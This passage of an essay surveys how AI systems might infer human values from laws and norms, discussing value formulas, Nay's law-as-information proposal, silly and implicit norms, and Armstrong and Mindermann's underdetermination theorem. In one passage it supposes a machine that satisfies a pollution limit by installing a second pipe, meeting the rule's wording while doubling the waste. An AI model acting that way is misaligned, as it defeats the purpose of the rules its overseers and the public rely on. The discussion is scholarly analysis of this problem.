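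His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. If we know that she doesn't want flu and believes the vaccine helps, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated. Conversely, we can infer from her vaccination that she doesn't want flu.

De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome *o* that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

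Here r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value, which is how good it is apart from its effects. Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the person's prospects with respect to another outcome, *x*. In a simple version:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

P(x | o) is how likely the person thinks *x* is if *o* happens. The first bracket is what she expects with *o*, and the second is what she expects without it.

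Some invented numbers show how this works for Miriam. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 0.1 if she gets vaccinated and 0.4 if she doesn't. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, so r(o) is 0. Then:

- with vaccination: (−10 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.9) = −1
- without vaccination: (−10 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.6) = −4
- V(vaccinated) = 0 + (−1) − (−4) = +3

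If Miriam hated needles so much that the injection itself was worth −5, the total would be −2 and she would refuse it. If she were already immune, vaccination would not change her chance of catching flu, and its value would fall to 0.

De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities must describe what vaccination causes, not merely what correlates with it. If mostly frail people get vaccinated, they might catch flu as often as everyone else, even though the vaccine protects them. Someone who compared only the two infection rates would wrongly conclude that the vaccine was useless.

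The same formula gives V(x). Flu may be worth −10 partly because it leads to missed work, and missed work may be bad because it leads to lost pay. The formula therefore expresses in numbers the distinction between instrumental and final values.

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected these connections because they usually represent values as a utility function. Such a function can record that Miriam gives vaccination a positive value, but not that she does so because of flu. A machine that saw her get the injection might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It might offer her another injection when she is already immune, and it would learn nothing about whether she would like a mask.

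He writes about individuals, but the formula could also describe a norm. Readers value a library's ban on phone calls because they expect less noise with the ban than without it. If no phone worked inside the building, the ban would not reduce noise, so it would be worth nothing to them. Applying the formula to a whole community would require deciding whose beliefs and intrinsic values to use, since readers and staff may differ in both.

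### What the formula leaves to be filled in

The formula needs a value of r(o) for everything that matters for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, because their rational structure makes them predictable. He gives good reason to think that nobody has to list scorpions, vaccines and masks separately. But the complexity thesis is mainly about final values, and the formula doesn't reduce their number. Most of the items on Frankena's list, including knowledge, beauty and love, would each need a separate r(o). De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research suggesting that people's minds compute expected value in a common currency. Even if they do, that doesn't show how many different things people value intrinsically.

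Court decisions can't easily supply these numbers. *Keeble* may show that productivity outranks less litigation, but the formula needs to know by how much.

The formula also depends on the person's beliefs. If Miriam thought the vaccine had no effect, its value to her would be 0, even though she disliked flu as much as before. If she thought it raised her chance of catching flu from 0.4 to 0.5, its value would be −1. A machine that saw her refuse the injection and assumed that she trusted vaccines might conclude that she didn't mind flu. De Font-Reaulx accepts that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of values and beliefs, but he thinks prior information helps. For example, if we know that a shopper who picks up a tin of anchovies hates them, we can infer that the shopper mistook the tin for tuna.

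When some of a person's beliefs are false, the machine needs a way to choose which beliefs to use. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who values smoking because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. Suppose the pleasure is worth +2 to him, so that smoking is worth +2 overall by his own beliefs. If smoking actually raises his chance of an illness worth −100 by 0.1, then by accurate beliefs smoking is worth 2 − 10, or −8. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help the man to smoke. The same question arises when legislators were mistaken about what a law would achieve.

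He proposes the formula but reports no experiment with it, so it is not yet known how well it would predict real people's values. Chorley and Bench-Capon, by contrast, could report how often their theories matched real decisions.

### Whether language models can supply the inputs

When Chorley and Bench-Capon built their theories, people had to read each case and record its factors by hand. Researchers had tried to automate this with SMILE, a program that looked for CATO's factors in case summaries and passed them to another program, IBP, to predict the outcome. Bench-Capon reports that IBP was right in more than 91% of cases when people supplied the factors, but accuracy was much closer to 70% when SMILE did.

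Language models are probably much better at this kind of reading. In Huang et al. (2025), human reviewers judged nearly all of Claude's value labels accurate. A model could presumably also identify the malice in *Keeble* and suggest a value for it. This would make it easier to draw up a list of values and link them to factors.

But a set of accurate labels may still be incomplete or unstable. A reviewer can confirm that productivity was at stake in *Keeble* without noticing that something else was too. The models that He and colleagues (2025) tested often disagreed about compliance with rules, and models may also disagree about the factors in a case. Even a small disagreement could matter, because including or leaving out one factor, the ownership of a pond, reversed a ranking.

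A model must also be able to distinguish a value from a superficial feature that accompanies it. If a woman keeps choosing frank, formal letters over tactful, chatty ones, she may care about honesty or may just like formal prose. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models generalize the deep value or the shallow preference. A model used to link factors to values would need to generalize the deep value consistently.

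A language model could supply many of the inputs to de Font-Reaulx's formula that people have in common. It can report that most people dislike being ill and believe that vaccines help, and give similar information about many situations that no survey has covered. This weakens his objection to statistical methods, at least where people have written about something similar. A model is less likely to identify Miriam's own distrust of vaccines or fear of needles. It may also give the actual chance of catching flu when the formula requires her estimate. The machine would have to get these inputs by asking her or watching what she does.

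Even if a language model could already list people's values, connect them to the facts of a case and estimate how much each one matters, court decisions would still provide a check on it. Someone could ask the model for the values at stake in a set of disputes, build a theory from half of the decisions, and see whether the resulting ranking of values explains the rest. Of the three theories of trade-secret law, the simple one failed once it had to deal with new factors, which shows that such a check can expose a bad ranking. However, the check can't reveal a value that made no difference to any of the decisions.

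## Whether laws and norms are a fair record of what people value

Chorley and Bench-Capon tested their theories against what courts had decided. A theory that matched every decision would have captured the courts' priorities, which could still differ from other people's. Anyone who infers values from norms must also assume that the norms fairly record what people value. Most of the debate about this assumption concerns law, which several authors have proposed as a guide for machines.

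### The case for law

John Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, made an ambitious version of the case in *Law Informs Code*. He describes law as both an engine that changes how people behave and a camera that gives a picture of what they want. Nay asks what a machine could learn about people from law, whereas earlier research on AI and law mostly focused on how to regulate machines or how machines could help lawyers.

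He expects laws to reflect people's values fairly accurately because legislators risk their jobs if they defy or misjudge public opinion. A statute is a little like a summary of many opinion polls, written by people with a strong interest in reading them correctly. Real polls mostly cover prominent issues, and the answers change with the wording of the questions. Laws also contain information about trade-offs. A ban on using a phone while driving suggests that people think the danger outweighs the convenience, which nobody could learn from a list containing "safety" and "convenience".

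Nay prefers giving the machine law to giving it an ethical theory. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and nobody has the authority to choose one for all the people a machine might affect. Even if developers settled on one, they would have no accepted way to revise it as moral opinion changed. Courts, by contrast, test laws in real disputes, and legislatures amend them. Nay also argues that because companies want to avoid fines and their managers want to stay out of prison, they have a motive to use machines with legal knowledge, even if they have none to use unusually moral machines.

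These arguments support different conclusions. If legislators follow public opinion, laws are good evidence of what people value. If legislatures have legitimate authority, people have a reason to accept laws even when they are poor evidence. A will similarly settles who inherits a house, even if the whole family knows the dead man had changed his mind.

This difference seems to be part of why Nay and one of his critics disagreed in an online discussion of his proposal. The critic called law only a partial expression of human values, and expected an advanced machine to combine it with fiction, direct observation and much else. Nay replied that democratic lawmaking was far from perfect but that he saw no better process that people would accept. The critic was asking where to find the best evidence, and more evidence is usually better, whereas Nay was addressing who has the right to decide.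 *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (Nay, 2025) presents the proposal again under the same main headings.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, by 17 researchers from law, computer science and other fields, makes a weaker claim for law, treating it as a "lower bound" that other methods should add to. A system that met this standard would not make fraudulent claims in an advertisement, even if fraud law did not apply to machines. The survey also proposes borrowing legal structures, such as the duty of loyalty, and lawyers' methods of interpretation. Neither requires laws to be a good record of values. Designers would still have to choose which country's laws a system should follow and whether to read them by their text or their purpose.

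The survey's main reason for using the content of laws is legitimacy. People may never agree on whether an act is right, but there is often a formal procedure for deciding whether it is lawful. The survey also points out that courts have worked out what rules mean in real disputes, while companies' documents for their models illustrate a principle such as fairness with only a few short examples. But even detailed rules require judgment. *Law Informs Code* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

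Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, thinks that law can guide machines' conduct as well as judge it. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the best available room costs $1,000 and an equally good one in the next city is much cheaper. Agency law offers a model for an assistant that serves its user and doesn't pick the room that earns its developer a higher commission. Contract law offers ways to interpret a vague instruction, and criminal law rules out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount. But whether the cheaper room is better depends on whether the user is going to the race and how much she dislikes crowds, and the law contains neither fact. Boeglin's argument mostly depends on law being a good model of how to serve someone within limits, which it could be even if it recorded people's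 values badly.

### Values that no law protects

It is usually legal to lie to a friend or make a child cry. A reader gave Nay these examples and asked whether there was any room for ethics outside the law. Nay agreed that there was. In *Law Informs Code* he concedes that the law leaves out many important values. He suggests that a user could choose an ethical framework for her own machine, while public law limits what the machine may do to other people.

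This arrangement protects the user's values better than those of the people her machine deals with. If both her framework and the law permit cruel remarks, nothing stops the machine from making one to her neighbour.

The lack of a law is also hard to interpret. Legislators might leave lies between friends legal because they think that such lies are harmless, that police inquiries into friendships would be worse than the lies, or that nobody could prove what was said. A machine that took "legal" to mean "acceptable" would be relying on a guess that the first explanation is right.

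The norm-based approach works better here than simply obeying the law, because it considers what laws are for. Many legal systems forbid lying in court, in advertising and in the sale of a house. In each case somebody relies on a statement and may suffer if it is false. Friends rely on each other's statements too, so a machine that understood the purpose of these laws could infer that people care about honesty between friends. It could check this against custom, since people who lie to their friends tend to lose them. But it could not learn from the law how much an ordinary lie matters.

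Another of Nay's readers pointed out that laws tend to deal with conflicts of interest, so they may miss values that are too obvious to cause any. Nay thought this showed why we need other sources besides law. For instance, parents want to hear their children laugh, but no statute records this because nobody has needed one. Customs help less here than they do with lies, because people rarely enforce what everybody already wants to do.

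Nay also admits that public law mostly prohibits things, so it is unclear how far it could help a machine choose which goals to pursue. Boeglin suggests that laws on public spending and benefits show positive priorities. Budgets are in money, so their amounts can be compared, whereas the court decisions that Bench-Capon and Sartor studied gave only a ranking. But a small budget doesn't always mean that people care little. A government can protect clean air cheaply by making factories pay for filters, and it spends almost nothing on friendship even though people value it.

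These omissions are not a serious problem for the 2026 survey, because a lower bound leaves room for other values. But someone who wants a machine to respect human values in general still needs a source for the rest. Treating the law as a lower bound also assumes that obeying it is the minimum of decent behaviour, and some laws have required people to behave badly.

### Laws that record power

The US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850 to help slaveholders recapture people who had escaped to free states. The Act barred the accused from testifying at their own hearings. The official who heard a case received $10 if he sent the person back and $5 if he didn't. Anyone who helped someone escape risked a $1,000 fine and six months in prison.

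A machine could easily have identified the purpose of the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Slaveholders wanted to recover what they regarded as property, and the Act was part of a compromise that its supporters hoped would hold the country together. Using Bench-Capon and Sartor's method, the machine could have correctly inferred that property and national unity outranked the liberty of people who had fled slavery in the Act. But this ranking would have been an incomplete account of what people in the United States valued, because it left out more than three million enslaved people, who had no vote and no part in making the law.

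The legal record did contain opposition. Several northern states passed laws to obstruct the Act, and Wisconsin's highest court held it unconstitutional before the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859. A machine that read all of this would have found that Americans disagreed, but it would still have learned from federal law which side had won.

When a critic objected that law is not always humane or just, Nay replied that nobody claims it is, and that he endorses the democratic process of making and changing law. Congress did repeal the Act, but not until 1864, in the middle of a civil war. Many of the people who pressed for repeal had judged the Act by religious and moral beliefs that federal law didn't contain. A machine that took its values only from federal law would have had no reason to agree with them until Congress repealed the Act.

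He also replies, in *Law Informs Code*, that researchers should give some laws more weight than others, depending partly on whether they express the views of historically marginalised groups. This would help, but it is difficult to do without relying on other values. If the weight depended on who could vote, nearly every American statute from 1850, including the laws against murder, would count for little, because women, enslaved people and most free Black Americans could not vote. To keep those murder laws and discard the Fugitive Slave Act, a machine would have to work out what the excluded people would have said. That is easy in this case, but it is much harder to say how to weigh laws on animals or on people who haven't been born, because we first have to decide how much their interests count. Nay himself writes that ethics should guide how researchers select and process legal data, so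 some ethical judgments have to come before the machine learns from the law.

Laws also differ from place to place. One critic mentioned reproductive rights, on which American states disagree, and another mentioned the differences between Islamic and secular Western law. A machine could learn from these differences that people weigh the same values differently, but it could not treat the laws as a record of one set of priorities. *Law Informs Code* deals only with American law, and Nay suggests looking for features that all legal systems share. The second critic expected such features to be easier to find in laws on contracts and property than in laws on marriage and sex. If so, the shared features would be least informative about marriage and sex, which are among the things people care about most.

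### Silly rules and unspoken norms

A machine could not find what some norms protect by studying what they require. People want everyone to drive on the right to avoid collisions, and driving on the left would work equally well, so the law doesn't show that they like the right-hand side. *Law Informs Code* acknowledges that such laws help people coordinate without expressing any value of their own.

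Other rules don't even seem to help people coordinate. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield call a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and ask why groups have so many silly rules. In their model, belonging to a group is worthwhile only if enough members enforce its important rules, but members can't see directly how many others would. They find out by watching what happens when somebody breaks a rule, and silly rules give them more chances to watch.

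For example, suppose a village has a rule against wearing hats indoors, and a newcomer thinks it equally likely that the villagers object to 80% of all offences or to only 40%. Each time she sees them object, the odds in favour of 80% double (0.8 ÷ 0.4). Each time they let an offence pass, the odds fall to a third of what they were (0.2 ÷ 0.6). If she sees them confront one thief, the odds are only 2 to 1. If ten people then wear hats indoors and the villagers object to eight of them, the odds rise to about 57 to 1. She can now be fairly confident that they would protect her from thieves, although she has seen only one theft.

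Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that silly rules made groups more robust and more adaptable after a shock to how stable they seemed. They suggest that AI systems may need to represent such rules to fit into human communities. A machine would be wrong to infer from the hat rule that villagers value bare heads, but it would also be wrong to ignore the rule as pointless. If it wore a hat and nobody objected, the villagers might begin to doubt that their neighbours would enforce any rule.

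On this account, even a silly rule has a reason, in the sense that it serves a social function, though few villagers could say what that function is. But it is hard to tell which rules are silly. A religious rule about dress may have no effect on welfare that an outsider can see, yet following it may be among the most important things in a believer's life. A machine that classed the rule as silly would miss a value that the rule records.

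Some norms are missing from the written record because nobody can write them down. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which they can't state in any standard form. Their example is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. People agree on when somebody is too close, but they have no shared rule for the right distance, and they may not know why they object. If asked what the norm is for, they may have no answer or make one up.

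A machine may still learn an implicit norm from examples. Leibo and colleagues recall that in 2016, AI researchers considered it hard to specify the common sense a cleaning robot would need to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Language models can now infer without special instruction that somebody is more likely to want the phone, presumably because they learned this from human writing. People write less often about how far apart to stand when talking, so a robot might have to learn that by watching them.

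But the norm-based approach also requires learning why people do what they do. A robot that had learned the usual distance might back away from a man who leaned in because he was hard of hearing. To know that it should stay where it is, it would need some idea of why people keep their distance, such as for comfort or privacy. People can't explain an implicit norm, so the robot would have to infer the reasons from the exceptions they make.

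### From what people enforce to what they ought to value

Leibo and colleagues define norms by the approval and disapproval that support them. By this definition, a norm need not benefit anyone, and they note that people's shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. Suppose each villager loses 3 units of happiness by following a custom, but 5 by breaking it because the neighbours stop calling. Every villager does better by following the custom, whatever it requires. If the neighbours also shun anyone who stays friends with an offender, each of them has a reason to keep enforcing the custom, so it can survive even if every villager would be glad to see it go.

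In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers corrected this mistake, the men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Someone who inferred the men's values from the custom would have been wrong about most of them, and would have learned more by asking each man in private.

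Even an accurate record of what people value would not show what they ought to value. The norm-based approach can seem to argue as follows:

1. People in this community enforce a certain norm.
2. The norm protects a certain good.
3. A machine should therefore protect that good.

The conclusion contains a "should" that appears in neither premise, which is the step from "is" to "should" that Hume noticed. The argument needs another premise, such as that machines should protect whatever the community's norms protect. No study of norms can establish that premise, and the Fugitive Slave Act is a reason to reject it in this simple form.

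Nay can offer a better premise, that machines should respect values people have endorsed through a democratic process. Many people who lose a vote accept the result on similar grounds. However, this premise covers far fewer norms than the approach draws on. Nobody voted on how close to stand to a stranger, and many people live under laws they had no say in. Nay recommends spreading democracy partly so that machines will have more democratically made law to learn from.

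In a set of notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketches a view of morality as a system of norms. If that is right, studying norms is a sensible way to study morality, and the gap between "is" and "ought" may be narrower than it looks. People would still have to choose between systems, since slaveholders and abolitionists each enforced norms on their own members.

A more modest reply is that the approach only tries to find out what people do value, which is a question of fact. The machine's builders then have to defend the decision to have it act on the answer, just as they would if they had written the list themselves. This avoids the logical mistake, but it means they can't justify everything the machine does by pointing to the community's norms.

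### Following the spirit of the law

Another objection is that a machine can't read the values in laws and norms unless it already understands human values well. This objection comes from a dispute over "law-following AI", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025. They want AI agents to refuse illegal instructions even when obeying would serve the user's interests. They also argue that law is a more objective and democratic standard than "human values", which people find hard to define and disagree about.

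Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, replies that the proposal doesn't settle whether a machine should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Suppose a regulation forbids any factory pipe to discharge more than 10 kilograms of waste a day. A machine that follows only the letter could install a second pipe, which would satisfy the wording but double the pollution. To follow the spirit, it has to infer what the limit is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this "collapses back into value alignment". A machine that can tell the spirit from the letter must already be capable of moral or social reasoning, which brings back the disagreements about values that law was supposed to avoid.

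This is a good objection to replacing human values with law as a target. The norm-based approach was never meant to avoid values, so returning to them is not a failure in itself. But the approach risks being circular. If a machine using Dworkin's method needs a full understanding of values to read the law, it can't get that understanding from the law.

How serious this objection is depends on how much the machine has to know beforehand. For the pipes, it needs to know that people want clean rivers, which is uncontroversial and probably mentioned in the regulation or the debates about it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that judges and officials in many contexts have to give reasons for their decisions. Where they have done so, a machine can begin by reporting the purposes others have stated, which takes much less moral judgment than working out a purpose alone. The objection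 is therefore weak for laws whose purpose is on record and widely accepted.

It has more force when people disagree. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 lists among its purposes conserving the ecosystems that threatened species depend on. *Law Informs Code* cites the Act as a symbol of how people see their relationship with the environment. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because its reservoir would destroy the known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. The Court concluded that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress then set up a committee that could grant exemptions, but the committee refused to exempt the dam. Later in 1979 Congress exempted it anyway, through an amendment to a spending bill.

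The purposes at stake in the Tellico case were debated very publicly. From the record, a machine could learn that Americans care about both wildlife and development, and it could learn the arguments for each. But it would find no agreement on how much the fish should count. Congress made the final decision, but its vote may reflect the influence of a few legislators more than what the public wanted. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members don't share the same aims. If the Tellico exemption was a settlement of this kind, it decided what would happen to the dam without recording how much anyone thought the fish was worth.

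The next dispute might be over a bridge and a rare frog. If there is time, the machine can leave the decision to a court or legislature, as Nay would want, since he insists that humans should keep making the law. The machine then doesn't have to weigh the arguments itself, so Hernandez Delgado's objection matters little. If it has to decide at once, it must judge for itself which of the arguments about the dam apply to the frog and how strong they are, and the objection holds. A public record also doesn't help when a law's purpose is clear but wrong. Supporters of the Fugitive Slave Act explained its purpose at length, and a machine could have followed the spirit of that law perfectly and still done wrong.

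## Why the same norms fit different values

A ban on phone calls in a library fits both a love of quiet and a dislike of telephones. When several sets of values fit the same evidence equally well, the evidence underdetermines the values. More evidence often helps, but some ambiguity would remain even for a machine that knew all of human behavior.

### How much a ruling reveals

Suppose a machine is used to infer why a town bans cars from its park but admits ambulances, a version of the rule that Hart and Fuller argued about. The two possible purposes under consideration are quiet and the safety of people on foot. Residents complain about noise more often than about accidents, so the machine initially assigns a probability of 60% to quiet and 40% to safety, or odds of 3 to 2.

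Bayes' rule gives the odds after each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | quiet) ÷ P(evidence | safety)

A town that wanted quiet would very probably ban cars, and so would a town that wanted safety, so both get a probability of 0.9. Either town would probably admit ambulances to save lives, so both get 0.8. The result is:

3/2 × 0.9/0.9 × 0.8/0.8 = 3/2

The machine's uncertainty has not changed. A hundred more decisions about lorries and motorcycles would not reduce it either, since both are noisy and dangerous.

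Then the council bans silent electric scooters. A town that cared only about quiet would have little reason to do this (0.1), but a town that cared about safety probably would (0.8):

3/2 × 0.1/0.8 = 3/16

Safety is now about 84% likely and quiet about 16%. A machine that can question the council should therefore ask about cases where its candidates predict different decisions. One that only reads past decisions is limited to the cases that came up.

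The calculation also compares only the accounts that the machine has included. The council may want to protect the lawns, which would explain the ban on scooters just as well as safety does. If the machine had started with 50% for quiet, 30% for safety and 20% for lawns, it would now have about 11%, 53% and 36%. The ratio of safety to lawns would still be 3 to 2. The machine needs another ruling to distinguish between them, perhaps on scooters that stay on the paved paths.

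It doesn't always need to separate the accounts, because they agree in easy cases, such as a delivery lorry. Underdetermination does harm only when the remaining accounts disagree about something important.

No number of rulings can eliminate every rival explanation. "Safety until 2030, and quiet after that" fits every decision so far as well as "safety" does. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of what machines provably cannot do, traces this difficulty to the philosophers David Hume and Nelson Goodman. It also describes the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no way of learning from experience is better than any other. For example, a council that can ban or admit each of ten kinds of vehicle has 1,024 possible policies. After it has ruled on nine kinds, two policies remain, one that bans the tenth kind and one that admits it.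 If all the policies were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely.

A learner therefore has to treat some patterns as more likely before it sees any evidence. People usually favour simple ones, a habit called Occam's razor. Occam's razor gives us a good reason to dismiss the account that mentions 2030, because that account is more complicated and explains nothing more.

### Quiet, enjoyment and welfare

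A rule can also have several purposes that are all correct. The council may want quiet so that visitors can enjoy the park, and want them to enjoy it because it cares about people's welfare. These purposes agree about lorries but not about everything:

| Purpose | Delivery lorry | Ice-cream van with loud chimes | Vaccination van with a noisy generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
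| Visitors' enjoyment | Exclude | Admit | Exclude |
| People's welfare | Exclude | Probably admit | Admit |

The machine can't use Bayes' rule to choose between quiet, enjoyment and welfare the way it chose between quiet and safety, because the council wants all three. It has to decide which of them to act on.

Exceptions to a norm give some evidence of the values behind it. If the council admits the ice-cream van, quiet can't be all it cares about. But the council might be pursuing visitors' enjoyment, or it might value quiet and ice cream separately and have decided that ice cream matters more here. The exception for ambulances is ambiguous in the same way. The council may have made it for the sake of welfare in general, in which case the vaccination van should get in too, or it may want quiet except when someone's life is in immediate danger, which would keep that van out.

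Lawyers call this the problem of levels of generality. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), a man who was almost certainly a girl's biological father asked the US Supreme Court for the right to visit her. Her mother was married to someone else, and California law presumed that the husband was the father. Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether tradition had protected men in exactly that position, and found that it had not. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, asked whether tradition had protected parenthood in general, which it plainly had. Scalia wanted judges to use the most specific relevant tradition because he thought general traditions left them too free to decide as they liked.

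That advice doesn't work for the park rule if the machine follows it all the way. The most specific purpose of the rule is to keep vehicles out of the park, which just repeats the rule. The most general purpose is to do good, which a machine can't use unless it already knows what is good. Between these extremes, a machine that acts on a narrow purpose will tend to allow too few exceptions, and one that acts on a broad purpose will tend to allow too many. Which level is better depends partly on which mistake would be worse, and the rule doesn't specify that.

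### Behaviour as a reward and a planner

So far, the machine's inferences have depended on the council being reasonably good at getting what it wants. If the council makes mistakes, its rules could fit many more values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published 2018) proved a theorem about this problem for a single person.

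Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers their reward, a score for how much they value each action in each situation. Since people don't always do what is best for them, the machine also needs an account of how the person gets from wanting things to doing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner. It includes the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If *R* is the reward, *p* the planner and *π* what the person would do in every possible situation, then:

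p(R) = π

The machine observes *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like having to name two numbers when you know only that their product is 12.

According to the theorem, for any behaviour *π* and any reward, some planner produces *π* from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces *π*. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even when the machine knows *π* completely.

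Take a man who buys a lottery ticket every week. The first row of this table gives a sensible account of him, and the others give accounts that predict his behaviour equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about him |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals but overrates small chances | Money | He wants to be richer and overestimates his chance of winning |
| Ignores the reward and produces his actual behaviour | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and simply acts this way |
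| Takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does |
| Takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He dislikes everything he does and always chooses the worst option |
| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward, reversed | He wants to be poorer but pursues every goal as if it were its opposite |

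Armstrong and Mindermann call the accounts in the second, third and fourth rows degenerate. A machine that relied on the third would never try to help him make better choices, because under that account he has no better choices to make, and one that relied on the last would try to take his money away.

They also apply an earlier result about how badly a machine can do if it doesn't know which reward is right. Regret is how much less reward the machine gets than it could have gotten. Whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

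### Why the simplest account is not the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the odd accounts, even though it ruled out the one that mentioned 2030. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program, the same measure used in the argument for the complexity of value.

A program that describes a planner and a reward needs only one more short instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the person's behaviour. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, because a short program can construct them from it, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

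The sensible pair probably needs much more information. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of a person has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of the lottery player's behaviour takes 10,000 bits, a degenerate pair takes 10,020 and the sensible pair takes 10,100. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a pair's probability for every extra bit. The degenerate pair then starts out 2⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible one, and no observation can reduce that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

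Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, but their arguments for this are mostly informal. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. The argument about the reversed pair is stronger, because turning a planner and reward into their opposites takes only a couple of minus signs. In any ordinary language, simplicity can therefore hardly distinguish a person's values from their reverse.

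Other versions of simplicity don't do better. Choosing the simplest reward implies that the man wants nothing, and choosing the simplest planner implies that he wants to do exactly what he does. Accounting for a program's running time doesn't help either.

Even opposite values can be natural explanations for the same act. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, and she stays in even though Bob has been betting confidently. She may want to win the money and be relying on the probabilities. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. In real life we could find out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann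 point out that we would need many assumptions about people to interpret what we saw.

### Laws as values plus a flawed process

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss individuals and not laws, but an extension of their argument seems to apply to norms. A community's norms result from its values and from the process that turns values into rules, which includes elections, lobbying, compromises and mistakes:

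process(values) = norms

A body of law alone cannot rule out any set of values, because the process that produced the laws could have ignored people's values and produced the same laws anyway.

Suppose a town bans food vans within 200 metres of a restaurant. The residents may want uncluttered streets, and the council may be serving them well. Or the residents may like food vans, and the restaurant owners may have too much influence over the council. The degenerate accounts also have counterparts here. One is that the residents want exactly the laws they have, each for its own sake, including the outdated ones and the drafting errors, and another is that the laws have nothing to do with what anyone wants.

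The argument about simplicity is less certain to carry over. A sensible account of which laws the residents really wanted would need many facts about particular votes and favours, so it is probably more complex than "they want the laws they have". However, Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't cover this case.

A machine could also read the council's debates and find out who paid for whose campaign, which would help a great deal in practice. But in the theorem, *π* already includes everything people say, so their words are more behaviour for the machine to interpret. A councillor who says the ban is about hygiene may be sincere or hiding a favour to a friend, and the machine needs some assumption about when councillors tell the truth.

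The theorem therefore makes it harder to check whether norms are a fair record of people's values. We recognised the Fugitive Slave Act as an unfair record by using what we know about who could vote and what enslaved people wanted, because the text of the Act would not have been enough.

### What assumptions about people can settle

But nobody seriously thinks the lottery player wants to be poor. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with sufficient data, will be enough to infer the rest.

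Such assumptions can be modest. We might assume that people seldom choose the worst option when the choice is easy, or that they usually mean what they say in private. If a machine gives the reversed planner a probability of one in a million, it can ignore the idea that the man wants to lose his money. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers estimated people's skill at a driving task by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles.

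Inference of this kind can work well on a narrow task. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economics and machine learning infer preferences by assuming that people choose what they expect to be best for them. Its largest example is Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Google Maps' recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality. It is much safer to assume that most drivers are fairly good at getting where they want to go than to assume that most laws achieve what most people want.

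Even the correct planner leaves some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for experts whose way of choosing the machine already knows. However much data the machine has, it can't distinguish a reward *r* from this one:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *β* is how much the person discounts the future, and *Φ* can assign any number to each situation. Over time the added terms cancel, except the one that depends on where the person started, so they can't affect her choices.

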